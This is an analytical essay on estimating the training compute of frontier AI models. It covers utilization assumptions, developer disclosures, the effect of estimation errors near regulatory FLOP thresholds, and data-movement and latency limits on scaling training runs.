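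The finding that final runs take a minority of the budget does not depend on the low MFU, because a higher value would make the runs cheaper and their share smaller. MiniMax's share would reach one half only if utilization were around 10 percent, less than half the middle value in the simulation. Denain and Wu add that these are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

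The peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP/s they used for MiniMax-M2, the only model in the sample trained in FP8, looks wrong. If the H800 matches the H100's peak speeds, as they write in a note, the figure should be 1,979 trillion, and their cost estimate for that model is about 30 percent too high.

### Anthropic's disclosure and Nesov's revision

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier.

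In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes RL and called it bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied by revising earlier estimates for the Claude Opus 4 models, and pointed out that "most" allows exceptions and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

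| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60 to 70% | about 40% |

The last row revises the utilization assumed for running models for customers, not training MFU. Nesov had used 60 to 70 percent to estimate Anthropic's cost of running its models for customers, then compared the result with reports of the company's profit margins. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so the old utilization would now imply margins that are too high. For training, Nesov's *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* (2026) had already assumed three months at 40 percent.

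With that value, 50,000 H100s at the FP8 peak give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 25,000 at the BF16 peak give 7.7 × 10²⁵. The estimate fell by a factor of four because the changes in number format and number of chips each halved it, and training utilization did not contribute. The lower ratio of tokens to parameters keeps the model fairly large. At 120 tokens per parameter, 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would only be enough for about 330 billion active parameters, which would make the margins even harder to match.

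Nesov's new combination fits Anthropic's statement, but so do others. With all 50,000 chips and the FP8 peak, the total would be the same if training utilization were 10 percent instead of 40, or if the run lasted three weeks instead of three months. A hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers, and knowing that the product is too high isn't enough to identify which to change. To find the mistake, outsiders would also need to know the chip-hours and the number format.

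Some estimates that don't use a utilization value may also be wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anyone who infers compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does when it lacks hardware data, will overestimate it for a developer whose algorithms are better than average.

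Training that totals less than 10²⁶ FLOP can still be expensive and use many chips. For example, a model might use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining at 40 percent utilization and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL at 5 percent. Pretraining would take 56 million H100-hours and RL 112 million, so RL would account for a fifth of the operations but two thirds of the chip time. Outsiders who inferred the chip time from the size of the cluster and assumed 40 percent utilization throughout would estimate the total at 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

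### Errors near a legal threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the models they cover, as did the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the government has since withdrawn. Developers must determine whether their own models exceed this threshold, and they can count operations from their own records. An outsider's wrong guess about MFU therefore doesn't change anyone's legal duties, but it does affect which developers regulators and the public believe the law covers, and whether they can notice one that failed to report a model it should have.

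Assuming a single utilization can mislead someone who monitors chips instead of models. At 40 percent of the BF16 peak, 32,500 H100s reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At 15 percent of that peak, it takes 86,700 chips, and at 30 percent of the FP8 peak, it takes only 21,700. A monitor who looked for clusters of at least 32,500 chips would flag many runs that stay far below 10²⁶ FLOP and miss efficient FP8 runs that exceed it.

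Such errors also affect forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If current estimates of training compute are systematically too high, a forecast based on them will overestimate the number of models.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. This worries Anthropic, and better estimates would not solve it. Since June 2026, the company has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Efficiency here means more capability per operation, which a developer can have even with a low MFU.

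Nesov is less pessimistic about monitoring compute. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms have since become three times as efficient. Matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, so whether monitoring works depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and updating them as the technology changes. Some error in the estimates is acceptable for this purpose. But for Beam, assuming 40 percent utilization made the pretraining estimate three times too high, and the possible values for RL differ by a factor of 20. Errors that large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, even one used only as a first filter.

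## Whether utilization will hold as training runs grow

Forecasts of future training runs usually assume that utilization will not change. For example, *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, projects that a training system built in 2028 for about $140 billion could support runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It assumes 40 percent utilization for three and a half months, the same values it uses for a 2024 cluster of 100,000 H100s.

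*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a paper partly from Epoch AI, instead calculates future utilization from the properties of the hardware. It concludes that moving data will take up a growing share of the chips' time once training runs exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### How chips share the work

Each training step processes a batch of tokens and then updates the model's parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the model as a stack of large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic, and consider four ways to divide that work.

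| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | What has to move between them |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch, using its own copy of the model | Proposed changes to every parameter, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's intermediate results, whenever it passes to the next group of layers |
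| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's intermediate results, on the way to and from its expert |

Developers combine these parallelism methods because the traffic from each method grows with the number of parts it splits the work into, while the total number of chips is the product of those numbers. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism.

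Pipeline parallelism needs little traffic between chips but can leave them idle, since the chips holding the last group of layers must wait for the first tokens to reach them. Developers therefore cut the batch into portions and send them through one after another. With p groups of layers and m portions, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m) of the time. For 8 groups, that is 47 percent with 8 portions and 10 percent with 64. A newer schedule removes all the idle time, but it still needs about twice as many portions as groups.

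Cutting the work into small pieces also causes delays inside each chip. In an 8-bit format, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. If two square matrices are less than about 900 numbers wide, multiplying them takes less time than moving them, so the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory.

### Why larger runs leave each chip less to do

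Training runs rarely last more than six months, according to Epoch AI, because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end of a longer run. A developer who wants much more compute therefore has to use more chips or faster ones.

Suppose a developer wants to use 100 times as much compute in the same time, with the same type of chip. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the model would have 10 times as many parameters and train on 10 times as many tokens. If the batch size stayed the same, each step would involve 10 times as much arithmetic, spread over 100 times as many chips. Each chip would do a tenth as much work per step, and training would take 10 times as many steps.

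A larger batch would give each chip more work per step, but beyond a critical size, adding tokens barely improves the batch's estimate of how the parameters should change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this critical size grows with the sixth root of compute. In the example, the batch could then be 2.2 times as large, but each chip would still do only about a fifth as much work per step.

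Their formula for the largest efficient run of a dense model is, in FLOP:

largest efficient run = (1 ÷ 480) × [(B ÷ L) × (C × t) ÷ (w² × n)]²

They apply it to servers with eight H100s each, using these values:

- B, the batch size: 4 million tokens
- L, the number of layers: 100
- C, the server's peak speed: 3.96 × 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations per second
- t, the length of the run: three months, or 7.78 million seconds
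- w, the width of the smallest block of parameters that keeps the server from waiting for the network: 26,400
- n, the smallest number of tokens that keeps it from waiting for memory: 591

The result is 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Because the formula squares the bracketed term, halving the batch or doubling the number of layers would cut the result to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the formula can only place the limit within an order of magnitude or two.

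They also ran a more detailed simulation, which searches for the best way to divide each run. It gave limits of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models on H100s and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. The limit for dense models on the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and network connections. The simulation ignores chip failures and assumes that every expert receives an equal share of tokens, so real runs would probably do worse.

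The limit is the point where MFU falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. If real runs lost the same proportion, a utilization of 40 percent would drop to 32 percent. Beyond it, the decline is gradual. By the paper's estimate, when bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would still provide about five times the computing speed.

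### The latency wall

Adding chips eventually stops speeding up training, because each matrix multiplication and each exchange between chips takes some minimum time, however little data has to move. The paper puts the combined delay at 9 microseconds, based partly on a measured minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100. These delays add up because layers have to run in order and each training step has to finish before the next begins.

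With two multiplications per layer in both the forward and the backward pass, a step takes at least 4 × layers × delay. Epoch AI considers a model with 120 layers, trained for three months on batches of 4 million tokens. Each step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so the run can include at most 1.8 billion steps. That is enough to train a model with about 400 trillion parameters, using around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips would not allow a larger run in three months unless the developer used fewer tokens per parameter, which would produce a worse model for the same compute.

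### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

In a 2024 report on whether scaling could continue through 2030, Epoch AI found that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Such runs would be ten times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to suffer. The report considered four possible limits: power, chip production, data and latency. Utilization is a factor in three of them, in different ways.

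The report assumes 40 percent utilization in its estimate for chips: 16 million H100-equivalents training in FP8 for six months would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For power, it scales up from the electricity demand of Llama 3.1 405B and doesn't state a utilization. But one of its examples, a 5-gigawatt site that performs 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, implies about 34 percent. Utilization affects the latency limit only through the number of chips that have to communicate, which an appendix says the report underestimates because "utilization worsens with scale".

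If utilization were half as high, the 16 million chips would reach only 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 32 million. Chip production would still allow that run, because Epoch AI's median forecast is that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training. Power would be a bigger problem. Epoch AI expects a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to need 6 gigawatts, and halving utilization would raise that to 12. That exceeds both the 10 gigawatts Epoch AI considers the likely maximum for one local network and its best guess of 8 gigawatts for a company that trains across several regions. With 8 gigawatts, the largest run would be about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

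The two results are compatible because a run can be feasible without being efficient, and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is far below the latency wall. They also assume different run lengths. In the formula above, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its length, so extending the run from three months to nine would raise the limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 2030 report allows runs of up to nine months. It does not model the memory bottleneck, although a note says Epoch AI expects that bottleneck to matter sooner than latency on current hardware. The report therefore makes a good case that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible, but a weaker one that it would reach 40 percent utilization.

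Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, directly extrapolates the growth in training compute of four to five times a year, reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. It does not revise the assumption about utilization, and its chapters on scale give no value for it. The report concludes that latency is not clearly an obstacle.

The newer report weakens the case for longer runs. It notes that training times for leading models have reportedly settled at around two months, and argues that rapid progress in algorithms and hardware discourages longer runs. If runs last two months instead of three, the largest efficient run under the formula is only 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

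### Ways to raise the limit

The table shows how far other changes would move the limit for dense three-month runs on H100s. The figure based on Zhang and colleagues' rule comes from Epoch AI, and the others come from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

| Change | Largest efficient run |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
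| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batches that grow as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Batches that grow as DeepSeek found in 2024 | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Larger batches look like the most promising option because they need no new hardware. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the paper's standard assumption gives a batch of about 27 million tokens, while Zhang and colleagues' rule gives about 105 million. Real batches may already be larger than the paper assumed. For a dense model with GPT-4's training compute, the paper's rule gives about 8 million tokens, while Epoch AI cites speculation that GPT-4's batches reached 60 million. GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, for which the paper allows larger batches, so the true gap is smaller. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's rule too optimistic to rely on, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more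 data than is optimal under the Chinchilla law.

Faster links help less if latency stays the same, as the table shows. In the paper's analysis of a system with much faster links between H100 servers, bandwidth stopped being the main constraint, and latency began to reduce utilization at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. NVIDIA has started to connect more chips at high speed. The paper's standard case has groups of eight H100s, while *Slowdown After 2028* describes a 2026 site with racks of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. But each Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many BF16 operations per second as an H100, so its memory and links have to improve by the same factor to keep up.

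### What the record of steady utilization shows

Utilization has changed little as clusters have grown. PaLM reached 46 percent on 6,144 chips in 2022, and Llama 3.1 reached 41 percent on 16,384 in 2024. In 2025, Meta trained Llama 4 on about 32,000 H100s at the equivalent of 39 percent of BF16 peak. That last figure overstates Llama 4's utilization relative to the other two, because Meta trained in FP8 and used only about 20 percent of the peak for that format.

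One explanation is that better software has made up for rising communication overhead. The SemiAnalysis benchmarks show that a year of software improvements can bring large gains. If this is why utilization has held steady, it will hold only while engineers keep finding improvements, and the room for further gains is limited. If the 74 percent that an H100 sustained in NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication test is a realistic ceiling, a run at 40 percent could not quite double its utilization.

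Another explanation is that communication overhead hasn't risen much, because models and batches grew along with the clusters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation predicts nearly constant utilization until runs approach 10²⁸ FLOP, so we can't use the historical record to test what they predict beyond that point.

Experiments that vary the number of chips are more informative, and support the paper's account of why batch size matters. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) tested a 2-trillion-parameter model on up to 12,288 GPUs. When the batch grew in proportion to the number of chips, speed per chip fell by 1.8 percent between 4,096 and 12,288 GPUs. When the batch stayed fixed, it fell by 8.3 percent between 6,144 and 12,288 GPUs. *Apertus* (2025) kept the batch at 16.8 million tokens while going from 32 to 4,096 GPUs, and speed per chip fell by 20 percent. Losses also occur on small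 clusters. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that MFU for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53 to 46 percent between 16 and 256 A100s.

If utilization kept falling by 8.3 percent with each doubling, five more doublings would reduce it by about a third. Developers can slow this decline by using larger batches, but the paper's model implies that utilization would fall faster once each chip has too little work.

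No known training run has been large enough to test whether utilization will hold near the proposed limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even Grok 4 used only about a fortieth of that. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in August 2026. A 90-day run using all of them at 40 percent of BF16 peak would perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a sixth of the limit.

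Low utilization at some recent developers is not good evidence that scale limits utilization either. The 11 percent that The Information reported for xAI describes the company's whole fleet, not one large run. Tom's Hardware attributes the inefficiency of xAI's first Colossus cluster to its mix of chip types. The 21 percent in the *Beam Model Technical Report* comes from only 6,144 chips, so factors other than size must explain most of the shortfall.

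Utilization is even harder to judge for training across several sites. Epoch AI expects such training to become common because single sites will run short of power. It cites Google's Gemini Ultra as a precedent but gives no utilization for that run. The sites would exchange updates once per step, and a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with batches of 27 million tokens would allow only 0.8 seconds per step. The exchange would take about 4 seconds over a single network switch of the kind Epoch AI describes. It would take about 0.16 seconds between sites spread across the United States at the low end of the bandwidth Epoch AI expects by 2030. The chips would then be idle for a fifth of each step, unless they could keep computing during the exchange. Batches of 105 million tokens would make each step longer, so the exchange would take only a twentieth of it.
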